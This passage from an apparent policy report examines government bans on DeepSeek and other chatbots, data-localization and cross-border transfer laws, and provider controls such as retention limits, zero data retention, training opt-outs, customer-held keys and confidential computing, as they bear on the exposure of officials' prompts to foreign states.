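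A broad rule is more practical in one respect, because an agency can more easily find out whether a product contains a DeepSeek model than whether that model ever contacts a Chinese server, and a supplier could change where the model connects after a check. The rule is still hard to enforce. In *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, Udinmwen (2026) describes tracking DeepSeek in other companies' products as a major challenge, and a supplier may not know which model its subcontractor uses.

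The order's ban on purchases covers products from DeepSeek and its affiliates, while the duty to remove extends to other companies' products. An agency might therefore argue that it may still buy a new American tool built on DeepSeek, but it would then have to remove the tool.

Some restrictions depend on where the prompt is sent. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told senators in May 2025 that the company did not let its employees use DeepSeek's app, partly because of where the data goes. At the time, Microsoft was selling access to DeepSeek's R1 model on its own cloud.

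### Earlier American bans and pending bills

American agencies began blocking DeepSeek long before the DHS order, each at its own discretion. Bloomberg reported in January 2025 that Pentagon employees had connected to DeepSeek's servers from work computers for at least two days before the department began to block the site. Thousands of military staff could still use DeepSeek's model through Ask Sage, an approved platform whose founder said it did not connect to Chinese servers. The Pentagon was blocking DeepSeek's own service but allowing use of its model weights, a distinction the DHS order does not clearly make.

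A law passed in December 2025 dealt with DeepSeek on the intelligence agencies' national security systems, according to TechCrunch reporting that Bot Mutiny cites. Congress attached it to the annual defence bill, which also required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems. Together with the DHS order, these provisions cover most of the federal government, but they might not cover a classified network at a civilian department. Such networks are normally cut off from the internet, so the risk there would come from a faulty copy of the model, not from prompts reaching China.

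Virginia's governor signed an order on 11 February 2025 that covers executive agencies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Executive Order 46 banning the use of DeepSeek AI*. The order bars DeepSeek from devices that the state owns or leases and from networks that it owns or maintains. The network rule applies to an employee's own phone only while it is using the office Wi-Fi.

Members of Congress have also proposed permanent federal bans:

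- Two House members, a Democrat and a Republican, introduced the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act on 7 February 2025, according to Inside Global Tech.
- A Senate bill defines its target as the DeepSeek application, or any successor from High Flyer, the Chinese investment firm behind the company. Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies* shows that the White House budget office would have 60 days to write rules for removing it.
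- A bipartisan bill from June 2025 would bar Chinese AI systems in general from federal agencies, with exceptions for research and counterterrorism, according to SecurityWeek's *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Block Chinese AI From Federal Agencies*.

None of these bills is known to have become law, and any that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse. The two that name DeepSeek would now add little in civilian agencies, except that a later Secretary of Homeland Security could not cancel a statute. The secretary can cancel the present order and must review it every year. The June 2025 bill would do more because it would stop agencies from replacing one Chinese chatbot with another.

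### Orders to the provider in Italy and South Korea

Data protection regulators can order a provider to stop processing residents' data. Italy's regulator, the Garante, has issued such orders to the providers of an American chatbot and a Chinese one, with different results.

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, partly because it saw no legal basis for training on that data. OpenAI responded by blocking Italian users. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after OpenAI gave people more information about how it used their data and a way to object to its use for training.

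DeepSeek's two Chinese companies told the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, in January 2025 that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante called the answer completely insufficient and ordered them on 30 January to stop processing Italians' data. By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but at first people who already had it could still use it, and DeepSeek's website still opened.

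An order like Italy's works well only on a provider that has something to lose in the country. OpenAI wanted European customers and could expect fines if it ignored the order, whereas DeepSeek had no European subsidiary and few assets that Italy could seize.

DeepSeek was more cooperative in South Korea. It acknowledged that it had paid too little attention to Korean privacy law, and on 15 February 2025 it withdrew its app from the country's app stores while the Personal Information Protection Commission investigated. Existing users kept the app, and anyone could still use the website. The commission could only advise users not to enter personal information.

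On 24 April the commission reported that DeepSeek had sent users' data to three companies in China and one in the United States without asking for consent or disclosing the transfers in its privacy policy. DeepSeek had sent the text of prompts, along with device and network information, to one of them, Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, an affiliate of TikTok's owner ByteDance. DeepSeek said it used the company's cloud service to improve security and the user interface. The commission judged that sending the prompts was unnecessary, and DeepSeek said it had stopped sending them on 10 April.

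This is much stronger evidence than the code on DeepSeek's login page, because a regulator established the transfer and the company did not deny it. But the transfer was between two companies, and the evidence does not show that the Chinese government received anything.

The commission told DeepSeek to have the prompts at Volcano Engine destroyed. The app returned to Korean stores on 28 April, after a ten-week suspension, with a revised privacy policy and a way to refuse the use of prompts for training. The suspension improved the terms for Korean users and revealed a transfer that nobody outside the companies had confirmed. But DeepSeek still stored Korean users' chats in China, so a Korean official who used the app in May was as exposed to Chinese law as one who had used it in January.

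### Bans for officials in Australia, Taiwan and Czechia

On 4 February 2025, Australia's Home Affairs department directed government bodies to remove DeepSeek's products, apps and web services from their systems and devices and to prevent new installations. The minister, Tony Burke, said that DeepSeek posed an unacceptable risk and that the decision was not about its country of origin. The direction did not apply to government-owned corporations such as Australia Post, or to private citizens.

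Taiwan had imposed a broader ban a few days earlier, covering central and local government, public schools, state-owned companies and critical infrastructure operators. For intelligence purposes, this is better than covering only the civil service, because a power company's engineers can reveal as much about the electricity grid as the ministry that regulates it. But the ban leaves out private chip makers, whose source code and designs a Chinese intelligence service would probably want more than most ministries' documents.

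The Czech government banned DeepSeek from public administration in July 2025, after a warning from the national cyber agency, NÚKIB. The agency cited Chinese laws on cooperation with the state and the amount of data DeepSeek collects. Its warning covered DeepSeek's apps, website and API, but not its open models when run locally without contact with DeepSeek's servers. Organisations regulated by the country's cybersecurity law, including some private ones, had to include the warning in their risk assessments.

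NÚKIB's exception limits the measure to the risk the agency described. A Czech ministry can run a DeepSeek model on its own machines and keep its prompts there, while an American agency that does the same may be breaking the DHS order. The exception requires someone to check that the local copy is isolated.

### Restrictions on American chatbots

China has the most extensive restrictions on American services. Its national filtering system blocks ChatGPT, and in February 2023 Nikkei Asia reported that regulators had told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer access to it through their products. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require chatbots for the Chinese public to follow the state's content limits, and allow the internet regulator to have foreign services blocked if they break the rules. No major American chatbot is known to have approval. American companies also block users in China.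 In July 2024, for example, OpenAI began blocking Chinese developers from its API.

These blocks mainly control what people in China can read. They also keep many prompts away from American companies, which explains why the Chinese government was alarmed to learn that Moonshot and DeepSeek had forwarded customers' requests to Claude.

Restrictions in democracies are narrower and seldom mention nationality. In February 2026 Politico reported that the European Parliament had switched off built-in AI features, such as writing assistants and summaries, on the work devices of members and staff. Its IT department had found that some of these features sent data to cloud services for tasks the device could have done itself, and it was still working out how much data they shared. The measure did not affect everyday programs such as email and calendars. The department also suggested similar caution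 on private devices.

AI features built into a phone or tablet are easy to overlook in a ban that names chatbots. An employee who would never paste a document into ChatGPT may tap "summarise" in a menu without thinking of it as sending a prompt to a provider.

India's finance ministry told its staff on 29 January 2025 to avoid AI tools such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek on office computers, because they put confidential government documents at risk. The next day India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the country would soon host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers. These positions are compatible because the ministry was worried about documents leaving government computers, whichever country received them, and a model that runs in India does not have to send them abroad.

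The American government has restricted American chatbots too. In March 2024 the House of Representatives barred its staff from using Microsoft's Copilot because the tool could send House data to unapproved cloud services. A rule based on where data goes and who has vetted the recipient covers a new Chinese service as soon as it launches, while a list of banned companies has to be updated first.

### Whether bans work

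No government has published figures on its employees' use of chatbots before and after a ban. An agency that blocks DeepSeek can count attempts to open it from office computers, but it cannot track what staff do on their own phones. The evidence is indirect, and most of it concerns the public rather than government employees.

In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied Italy's suspension of ChatGPT by comparing more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries who published code on GitHub. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered. Over the same period, Italians searched more for VPNs and made more use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location.

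The quick recovery suggests that many programmers got around the block within days. But the researchers measured published code, not ChatGPT use, so some programmers may instead have switched to other tools or gone back to working without one. Programmers are also better than most people at getting around a block. A tax inspector or a diplomat might have given up, so the ban may have stopped the people who matter more to an intelligence service.

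Use of DeepSeek's app in South Korea fell sharply before the country suspended it. The tracking service Mobile Index estimated that the app had about 190,000 daily users there on 28 January 2025 and about 75,000 a week later. The app was not removed from app stores until 15 February, so the suspension did not cause this fall. Curiosity had faded, and several ministries had blocked the app after warnings in the press. Comparing January with March would therefore overstate the suspension's effect.

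China's block has been in place the longest, but its documented failures involve users with apparent government links, the group it should protect best. The user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT for help against Sanae Takaichi got past both China's filters and OpenAI's exclusion of Chinese users. The other users with apparent government links whose prompts OpenAI has described also got past both barriers. These cases do not show how many officials obeyed the rules, because OpenAI sees only those who broke them. Even if a block stops 99% of officials, the rest may still reveal a few useful plans to a foreign provider.

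There is little direct evidence on whether users of a banned Chinese chatbot move to another one. The rush from TikTok to RedNote in January 2025 shows that some people will, partly in protest. Chatbot users have more choice than TikTok users did, since American and European services do the same job. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek had 89% of the chatbot market in China, 56% in Belarus and 43% in Russia, but far less in most of the West. Microsoft competes with DeepSeek and its figures are estimates, but they suggest that DeepSeek does best where American services are unavailable or hard to pay for. If a country with several good alternatives bans Chinese chatbots, most prompts will probably go to American companies instead, while a ban on American chatbots may send prompts to China.

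Private phones are the largest gap in bans on official devices. In a survey that Microsoft published in October 2025, 71% of British employees said they had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work. Microsoft sells an approved alternative, so it benefits from a high figure, and the survey covered all kinds of employers, not just government. Still, the result suggests that banning a useful tool will not by itself stop people from using it.

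Giving staff an approved chatbot should help, but exceptions can undo that benefit. DHS already had its own chatbot, DHSChat, which kept prompts inside the government's network. Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting head of CISA, still got permission to use ChatGPT instead. Under the DeepSeek order, CISA decides which exceptions to grant.

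## What data-localization and transfer laws do to prompts

Data laws govern where information may go, regardless of which program sends it, whereas a chatbot ban applies to particular products. Some data laws require data to be stored within the country, some set conditions for sending it abroad, and some forbid sending it to named countries.

A ministry official might paste a list of 200 colleagues, with their names, jobs, home addresses and phone numbers, into a foreign chatbot and ask for a holiday rota. The request is routine, but the list would help a foreign intelligence service decide whose chats to read. Whether the official breaks the law depends on the country, but the provider has the list as soon as the official sends the prompt, even if sending it was illegal.

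### Storage at home in China and Russia

Data localization is a legal duty to store or process certain data inside a country, or a legal limit on sending it abroad. China's Cybersecurity Law requires operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks, to store personal information and "important data" in mainland China. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 puts a similar duty on state bodies for the personal information they handle. They may send it abroad only when necessary and after a security assessment.

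An official in Beijing who pasted the list into ChatGPT would break the rules by sending a copy abroad without an assessment, even though the original would still be on the ministry's server. A private company would have more freedom. Since March 2024, most companies in China have been able to send ordinary personal information on fewer than 100,000 people a year abroad without any official procedure.

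Since September 2015, Russian law has required anyone who collects Russian citizens' personal data to record it in a database in Russia. An amendment in July 2025 tightened this into a ban on using foreign databases when collecting the data. A ministry that keeps its staff list in Moscow has already met this requirement, but it must notify Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator, before sending a copy abroad. Roskomnadzor counts China, but not the United States, among the countries that protect data adequately. The ministry could therefore start sending data to DeepSeek as soon as it had filed the notice, but would have to wait for a review before sending any to OpenAI.

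Russia blocked the networking site LinkedIn in 2016 for storing Russians' data abroad. In 2020 a Moscow court fined Facebook and Twitter 4 million roubles each, then about $63,000, for the same violation. Such penalties would have little effect on OpenAI, which does not offer ChatGPT in Russia.

Storage rules also fail when users don't know where their prompts go. The Kimi user who submitted camera data from Chengdu had chosen a Chinese service, but Moonshot forwarded the request to Anthropic in the United States. China's localization rules, which are among the strictest in the world, did not prevent this.

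### Europe's conditions for sending data abroad

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not require storage in Europe. It lets an organisation send personal data to another country if the data will have essentially the same protection there. The European Commission can issue an adequacy decision, which finds that a country, or a group of companies in it, offers such protection. Without one, the sender usually relies on standard contractual clauses, a contract template in which the recipient promises to protect the data.

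A contract does not bind a foreign government, so the sender must also assess which authorities could demand the data and whether the recipient could still keep its promises. If it couldn't, the sender must add safeguards or keep the data in Europe. Encryption with keys held in Europe can protect a stored backup, but an ordinary chatbot needs the prompt in readable form. In 2021 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, could not think of a technical measure that would work for cloud services that need readable data in a country with excessive government access.

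The duty to assess transfers comes largely from *Schrems II*, a 2020 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice in a case involving the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems. The Court struck down Privacy Shield, an EU-US data-transfer agreement, as it had the earlier Safe Harbor agreement in 2015. According to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025), the Court struck down both because American surveillance practices did not meet EU standards for privacy and redress.

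Meta nevertheless kept sending Europeans' Facebook data to the United States under standard contractual clauses, and in May 2023 the Irish regulator fined it €1.2 billion and ordered it to stop. Before the deadline, the European Commission adopted a third agreement, the Data Privacy Framework, which made such transfers lawful again.

That framework is still in force and has more than 3,700 participating organisations, Duball (2026) reports in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul it. He argued that the American court reviewing Europeans' surveillance complaints was not independent, and that US agencies could collect data in bulk without prior authorization. The General Court dismissed the case on 3 September 2025, but noted that the Commission could suspend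 or repeal its decision if American law changed, according to Engadget's *European court rules in favor of the latest US and EU data*. Latombe appealed, and the Court of Justice had not ruled by 19 November 2026.

On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. The FTC enforces the privacy promises that companies make under the framework. In *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, noyb, the privacy group that Schrems founded, counts 259 references to the FTC in the Commission's decision and concludes that the framework has collapsed. The EDPB asked the Commission in July to review it. Louisa Klingvall, a Commission official, replied to such doubts in November that the ruling mostly affects the framework's commercial side, not government access to data.

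Klingvall's distinction is reasonable, because the FTC never supervised American intelligence agencies. But noyb also points out that the court that hears surveillance complaints is part of the Justice Department and is independent because of an executive order. noyb reads the ruling to mean that the president must control every executive body, and if so, the court's independence looks weak too. This is the more serious objection for anyone worried about intelligence agencies reading prompts.

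Even if the framework falls, companies will probably return to standard contractual clauses, as they did in 2020, and European prompts will still reach American servers. The European rulings have changed American surveillance more than they have reduced the flow of data, because they helped bring about the 2022 executive order that gave foreigners some safeguards.

### Berlin's case against DeepSeek

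The EU has no adequacy decision for China. On 6 May 2025, Meike Kamp, Berlin's data protection commissioner, asked DeepSeek to withdraw its app from German stores, stop sending users' data to China, or meet the legal conditions for doing so. DeepSeek did not comply. On 27 June, the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) announced that it had reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content. Kamp said DeepSeek had offered no convincing evidence that Germans' data had equivalent protection in China.

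The report relied on Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which lets anyone notify a platform of illegal content. The platform must review the notice but doesn't have to agree with it. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) says that Apple and Google did not act on the notices and that the app remained in their German stores.

Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* summarises Théodore Christakis's objections to Berlin's approach, among them that the notices left two private companies to judge a complicated privacy dispute. Christakis would turn to app stores only as a last resort, against companies that refuse to cooperate and have no base in the EU. He would then use Article 9 of the same act, which lets authorities issue binding orders that the recipient can challenge in court.

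Christakis also argues that Berlin accused DeepSeek of breaking the wrong rule. According to the EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2021 on the Interplay between the application of Article 3* (2023), the GDPR's chapter on transfers applies only when an organisation subject to the GDPR passes data it is handling to a different organisation outside Europe. The guidelines give the example of Maria, a woman in Italy who types her address into a foreign clothing shop's website. No organisation has exported her data, because she gave it to the shop herself. On this view, there is also no "transfer" when a German tells DeepSeek about a divorce, even though the words go straight to China.

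The argument is convincing for people who type about themselves, but the company that receives a prompt may pass it on. If the clothing shop sends Maria's order to a separate company outside Europe for processing, the EDPB does count that as a transfer. Berlin's statement mentions "Chinese data processors" but does not name them. South Korea had already found that DeepSeek sent prompts to a ByteDance affiliate. If European prompts also went to such a company, Berlin's claim would be right for that step.

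The official's list differs because it belongs to the ministry and describes 200 other people. The ministry is subject to the GDPR, so it makes a transfer when a staff member sends the list to DeepSeek for work. It has no adequacy decision to rely on and presumably no contract with DeepSeek, so the transfer is unlawful. The Dutch regulator gave a similar warning in 2025. According to Christakis and Raj, its chairman said that other people's data could end up in China without their knowledge, possibly making the user responsible.

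A German regulator could order the ministry to stop but could not fine it, because German law exempts public authorities from these fines. If the official had used ChatGPT, the list would have gone first to OpenAI's Irish company, which would be responsible for any transfer to the United States. The ministry would still have to justify giving that company 200 home addresses.

The dispute about the word "transfer" affects how a regulator should argue its case more than it affects DeepSeek's duties to its users. The GDPR's other rules, including the duty to keep data secure, apply to DeepSeek either way. The EDPB says a company must consider the risk of excessive government access even when there is no transfer. Italy's regulator used the security rule against DeepSeek, an approach Christakis and Raj consider more precise than a claim based on transfer. DeepSeek still keeps European users'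 chats in China despite these legal arguments.

### The American ban on bulk data

The United States applies its restrictions to named countries. The Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), codified at 28 CFR Part 202, took effect on 8 April 2025. The rule covers China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela, along with companies and people tied to them, according to CU Anschutz's *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule*.

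The rule regulates four kinds of deal: data brokerage and vendor, employment and investment agreements (listed in the technology industry group CCIA's 2024 comments on the draft). It prohibits data brokerage, meaning the sale or licensing of data and similar commercial deals. It allows most of the others if the American side follows security requirements that keep the foreign side from reading the data. Deals involving human genetic data face stricter limits.

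A deal counts only if it involves "bulk" data, which means more than a set number of Americans within 12 months.

| Type of data | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 people |
| Other large-scale biological data, such as protein profiles | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints or voiceprints | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health data | 10,000 people |
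| Financial data | 10,000 people |
| Personal identifiers | 100,000 people |

The rule applies to any amount of two kinds of government-related data: precise location data from listed sensitive sites, and sensitive data that a party to the deal markets as being about current or recent government employees or contractors, or about former senior officials.

The rule exempts several activities, including personal communications, travel, most financial services, routine administration within a corporate group, and the official business of the US government. It relies on an emergency powers law that does not let the president restrict personal communications or the exchange of informational materials. Federal judges cited those limits in 2020 when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok.

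An American who types into DeepSeek's free app is almost certainly outside the rule. The user is not selling or licensing data, and a free chat is hard to describe as a vendor agreement, although a lawyer could argue that users give their data in exchange for the service. Even then, the volume would be too small. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Bulk* section adds up data only across deals between the same American and the same foreign party, so if a million Americans each described an illness to DeepSeek, each person's data would be counted separately.

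The data rule also wouldn't cover a US official who pasted the personnel list. The list has 200 names, far below the threshold of 100,000, and the rule doesn't treat names, addresses and phone numbers as covered identifiers when they are linked only to one another. The provision without a minimum doesn't apply because the official isn't marketing the list as government data. The exemption for official business might also cover the prompt. In a civilian agency, the DHS order against DeepSeek would be a much bigger obstacle than the data rule.

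The rule is more likely to apply to a company that forwards other people's prompts. Suppose an American health app pays to send its users' questions to DeepSeek's servers. That is a vendor agreement, and all the app's users count towards one total. Once more than 10,000 of them had described their health in a year, the company would have to keep DeepSeek from reading the data or stop sending it. An example in the Code of Federal Regulations (2025) treats a vendor agreement this way. DeepSeek cannot answer questions it cannot read, so in practice the company would need another model provider or have to run its own copy of the model. The company could argue that its users' chats are exempt personal communications. No court is known to have decided this question.

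Congress passed a separate law on data brokers in April 2024, in the same package as the TikTok law. It forbids brokers to give sensitive data about Americans to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies those countries control. The law applies to any amount of data, and its list of sensitive data includes private messages, login details and anything that reveals a person's military service. But it covers only companies that sell or share data they did not collect directly from the people it describes, as Privacy World's *Transferring U.S. Data Overseas* (2025) explains. It therefore doesn't apply to people who give DeepSeek their own sensitive data. The broker that obtained chats from Urban VPN's browser extension could break the law if it sold Americans' chats to a Chinese company.

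Both American measures therefore make it harder for China to buy prompts but do little about prompts that Americans hand over themselves. Like the GDPR, they protect only information about people, so none of the three covers a draft sanctions announcement or a page of source code that contains no personal details. China's category of "important data" can include such material, so its rules fit intelligence risks more closely.

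### What storage at home changes

American law can require companies such as Microsoft to hand over data they store abroad, which weakens the usual argument for localization, that a foreign state cannot get data that never leaves the country. That argument was once partly true of the United States. In 2013 American prosecutors obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and in 2016 an appeals court in New York ruled that the warrant did not reach data abroad. Congress reversed that result in 2018 by passing the CLOUD Act.

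Storing prompts domestically also fails to protect them from foreign access if the model runs abroad or if employees of a foreign parent company can open the data remotely, as in the Irish case against TikTok.

European law deals awkwardly with local subsidiaries of foreign companies. An example in the EDPB's guidelines is a Danish company that hires an EU firm with a foreign parent. There is no transfer if all the data stays in the EU and the parent has no access to it, but if the EU firm later obeys a demand from the parent's government, that disclosure is a transfer. The Danish company is supposed to check beforehand whether the EU firm can offer enough protection, but it may never learn of a secret order.

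Local storage still offers some protection. If DeepSeek kept Korean users' chats in Seoul, a Chinese security officer could no longer get them from a data centre in China. Someone at the company would have to retrieve them, perhaps in breach of Korean law, and a Korean employee might refuse. Korea's regulator could inspect the servers and confirm a deletion instead of relying on DeepSeek's assurance. A provider with local servers and staff also has more to lose by ignoring the regulator.

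These benefits are much greater if the operator is also domestic and nobody abroad can open the logs. To get the prompts, a foreign state would then usually need to hack the operator, recruit an employee or ask for help through diplomatic and legal channels.

### The costs of keeping data at home

Keeping data in one country makes it easier for an enemy to find and easier to lose. In September 2025 a battery fire at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, shut down hundreds of public services and destroyed about 858 terabytes of officials' work files, which the government had not backed up elsewhere. The fire was an accident, and backups in a second Korean city would have limited the damage.

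A small country at war may not have a second city where it can store data safely. In February 2022, a week before the Russian invasion, Ukraine changed its law to let government data move to foreign cloud services. Microsoft's *Defending Ukraine* (2022) reports that an early Russian missile attack hit a government data centre. Microsoft has a commercial interest because it sells cloud services, but Ukraine's decision to change its law is strong evidence that storing data at home can be dangerous.

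Storing data locally does not by itself make it harder to hack. The personnel records stolen from the US government in 2015 were stored in the United States. Peter Swire and DeBrae Kennedy-Mayo argue in *The Effects of Data Localization on Cybersecurity* (2022) that strict localization can make defence harder, because security teams detect attacks by comparing records from many countries. They found that strict localization would impair 13 of the 14 groups of controls in a widely used security standard. They examined how companies organise security and did not count breaches.

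For many users, their own government is a bigger danger than a foreign one. A Russian who discusses the war in Ukraine with a chatbot, for example, probably has more to fear from the FSB than from the CIA. Storing data in the user's own country can add to this danger. In 2018 Apple moved Chinese customers' iCloud data to a state-owned company in Guizhou province and stored the encryption keys in China as well. Until then, Reuters reported, Chinese authorities had needed to go through the American legal system to get the data. The move reduced American power over Chinese users' photos and messages but made it easier for the Chinese police to demand them.

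Localization can also deprive people of better services, because a provider may leave a small market rather than build servers there. Christakis and Raj warn that Europe's action against DeepSeek may make it more dependent on American AI. They report that DeepSeek's downloads rose 960% worldwide in the nine months after R1's release, so a company can grow quickly without giving European rules much priority.

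The security case for localization is strongest for a limited set of data, such as personnel files, defence plans and the designs of critical infrastructure. Foreign intelligence services have a clear interest in this data, and the state can afford to store it at several secure sites. The case is much weaker for the whole population's chats, where localization may mainly give domestic police a convenient archive.

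### AI services under national control

A government that wants its officials to use chatbots without sending prompts abroad can arrange for a service whose servers, staff and owners are subject to its own law. A domestic company can run a foreign open-weight model, so the government doesn't have to train one. Training a model at home costs more, but it lets the country inspect the training data and avoid depending on a foreign developer to keep releasing weights.

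Switzerland has trained its own model and hosts it domestically. On 2 September 2025, two federal universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, an open-weight model they trained in Lugano. Swisscom, a telecoms company majority-owned by the Swiss state, offers it to businesses from data centres in Switzerland. Swisscom has no foreign parent company that another government could order to hand over prompts. The service depends on American chips, but buying them from Nvidia doesn't give Nvidia access to the prompts. Swiss authorities can still demand data from Swisscom.

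The drawback is lower quality. On the developers' own tests of general language understanding, the larger version of Apertus averaged 67.5%, about the same as Llama 3.1 70B (67.3%), which Meta had released 14 months earlier, and below a model of similar size from Alibaba (69.8%). That is good enough for summarising a memo or drawing up a rota, but the best closed models were already well ahead on difficult work such as programming, so an official with a hard problem would have a reason to go back to a foreign service.

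Prompts to a national model are not always processed in its home country. People outside Switzerland can use Apertus, the Swiss model, through Public AI, a non-profit service that runs on computers contributed by partners in several countries. Public AI sends each request to whichever computers are available, so a server outside Switzerland may answer it.

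## Which retention, training and access controls reduce the exposure

A ministry that has no national AI service, or finds it too weak, can use a foreign provider and limit what that provider keeps, trains on and reads. Prompts can be exposed in several ways, and each control prevents only some of them. A government can demand old chats or order the provider to copy new ones, a hacker can steal the logs, a model can repeat prompts it was trained on, and an eavesdropper can watch the traffic. Most controls are only promises by the provider, so it also matters whether anyone outside the company can check that they work.

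### Thirty days or two years

Suppose a ministry has 1,000 staff who each send a chatbot 20 prompts a day, every day of the year. If the provider deletes prompts after 30 days, its log holds 600,000 at any time. If it deletes nothing, the log reaches 14.6 million after two years. An intelligence service that then obtained the full log once, through a legal demand or a break-in, would get 96% fewer prompts under the 30-day rule.

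The rule does not protect against live collection, in which the service receives a copy of each new prompt as it arrives. A year of live collection yields 7.3 million prompts, whether or not the provider later deletes them. A service that demanded the log every 30 days would also get every prompt.

Short retention therefore limits access only to older messages. It helps most when an intelligence service becomes interested in someone long after they started using the chatbot. If an official becomes a minister in June, a 30-day log goes back to May, while a full one might cover two years of complaints about money and colleagues. Short retention does less to protect secret plans, because most of those that are still secret appear in the latest month of messages. A month of messages is also enough to profile someone. The Rutgers researchers' model could guess country and gender fairly well from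 about fifty messages, and each of these employees would have 600 in the log.

### Zero data retention and its exceptions

Zero data retention protects users more than a 30-day retention limit, because no old chats should be left to expose in a later data demand or break-in. The 2025 court order that made OpenAI preserve chats also didn't apply to API customers with zero data retention. But a state could still order a provider to copy prompts as they arrive.

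By default, OpenAI keeps API customers' prompts for up to 30 days to detect abuse. Customers need OpenAI's approval for zero data retention, which covers ordinary chat requests but not uploaded files, stored conversations or OpenAI's hosted agents. Even for requests that qualify, encrypted fragments of the model's working data can stay on the server for up to 24 hours. If the model uses another company's tool, that company's retention rules apply to whatever the tool receives.

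OpenAI also keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse, so that staff can review and report them. It can withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer for a particular model after giving written notice. It may then store the customer's prompts in encrypted form and let no employee read them "unless required by applicable law". It may instead let employees read prompts that its software has flagged, but only to investigate or prevent severe risks.

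Anthropic went further in June 2026, when it began requiring at least 30 days' data retention for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies this rule wherever customers use those models, including on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers some models only to customers who agree to let it retain their data and share it with the model's developer. A company that chose Amazon to keep its prompts away from Anthropic could therefore allow Anthropic to receive them by changing one setting.

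The rule is a security measure. A hacker can split an attack into many requests that each look harmless, so a system that keeps no record of past requests may never detect it. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular and to "pose real risks to our business success". A state can also demand the logs that help a provider catch another state's hackers.

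Both companies have since proposed storing the monitoring data with the customer instead. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes software that looks for suspicious patterns across a customer's stored prompts and reports only the type and severity of a problem. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system that sends its warnings to the customer's own staff. Anthropic planned to release it in stages from autumn 2026 and is letting eligible customers use some of these models without retention until then.

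This means the AI developer no longer holds the log, but the log may still be under American jurisdiction. The storage services that Anthropic gives as examples belong to Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A French ministry that used one of them would have moved its prompts from one American company to another, so its protection would depend on who held the encryption keys.

An outsider cannot confirm that a provider has stored nothing. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* notes that a routine software update could start logging prompts without any researcher being able to detect it. Dragos used planted secrets to catch intermediaries passing on prompts sent with a request for zero retention, but finding no leak this way would not show that a provider had kept a promise not to store prompts.

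### What a training opt-out changes

Opting out of training usually doesn't stop the provider from logging prompts. OpenAI has not trained on API customers' data since March 2023 unless they agreed, but it still keeps an abuse log for 30 days by default. An opt-out therefore gives almost no protection against a legal demand for the log unless it also shortens retention, as it does for Claude's consumer accounts.

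Opting out of training has a small direct benefit because models rarely memorize text they have seen only once. But it also keeps chats away from the people and software that prepare training data. The ChatGPT images that OpenAI's agents posted on public hosting sites all came from users who had not opted out. Opting out is free, but it does not alter models that the company has already trained, so users should do it before they type anything sensitive.

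Checking whether a company honors a training opt-out is almost impossible. A user could plant an odd sentence in a chat and test later whether a new model completes it. If it does, that would be good evidence that the company broke its promise, but the company might have trained on the chat even if the model fails the test.

### Regions and keys

Data residency lets customers choose where a provider stores their data, but not always where the model runs. OpenAI's documentation lists ten regions for API customers, but OpenAI offers to run models within the region in only three of them, the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates. In the other seven, including Japan, India and Britain, it promises only local storage, so it may process a Japanese ministry's prompt abroad and keep it there temporarily. For newer models, customers pay 10% more to use a regional service.

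The promise also doesn't cover what OpenAI calls system data, which includes account information, usage statistics and the profiles of a customer's staff. American law can still apply to the prompts whichever region the customer chooses.

Customer-held keys give more protection because the provider encrypts stored chats with a key that the customer controls, often through a separate key service that records each use. If the customer withdraws the key, the provider can no longer open those chats, even under a court order. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* lists such keys as an option for business customers, and Anthropic offers them to some organisations along with logs of who has accessed their data. The customer needs to keep the key where the provider's home government cannot reach it. If a German company keeps its key in an American cloud's key service, US authorities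 could try to get both the chats and the key from American companies.

These encryption keys protect stored chats but not prompts the model is processing. The model calculates its answer from patterns in the words, and encryption hides those patterns, so the server must decrypt the prompt first. Whoever controls the server can then copy it. During its dispute with the New York Times, OpenAI told users that its long-term plans include encrypting ChatGPT messages on the user's device, but it has not explained how the model would process them.

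### Sealing the server

Confidential computing tries to close that gap. The server still decrypts the prompt, but inside protected hardware that is designed to keep out even the company running it. Apple launched one of the best-documented examples, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. It works in five steps:

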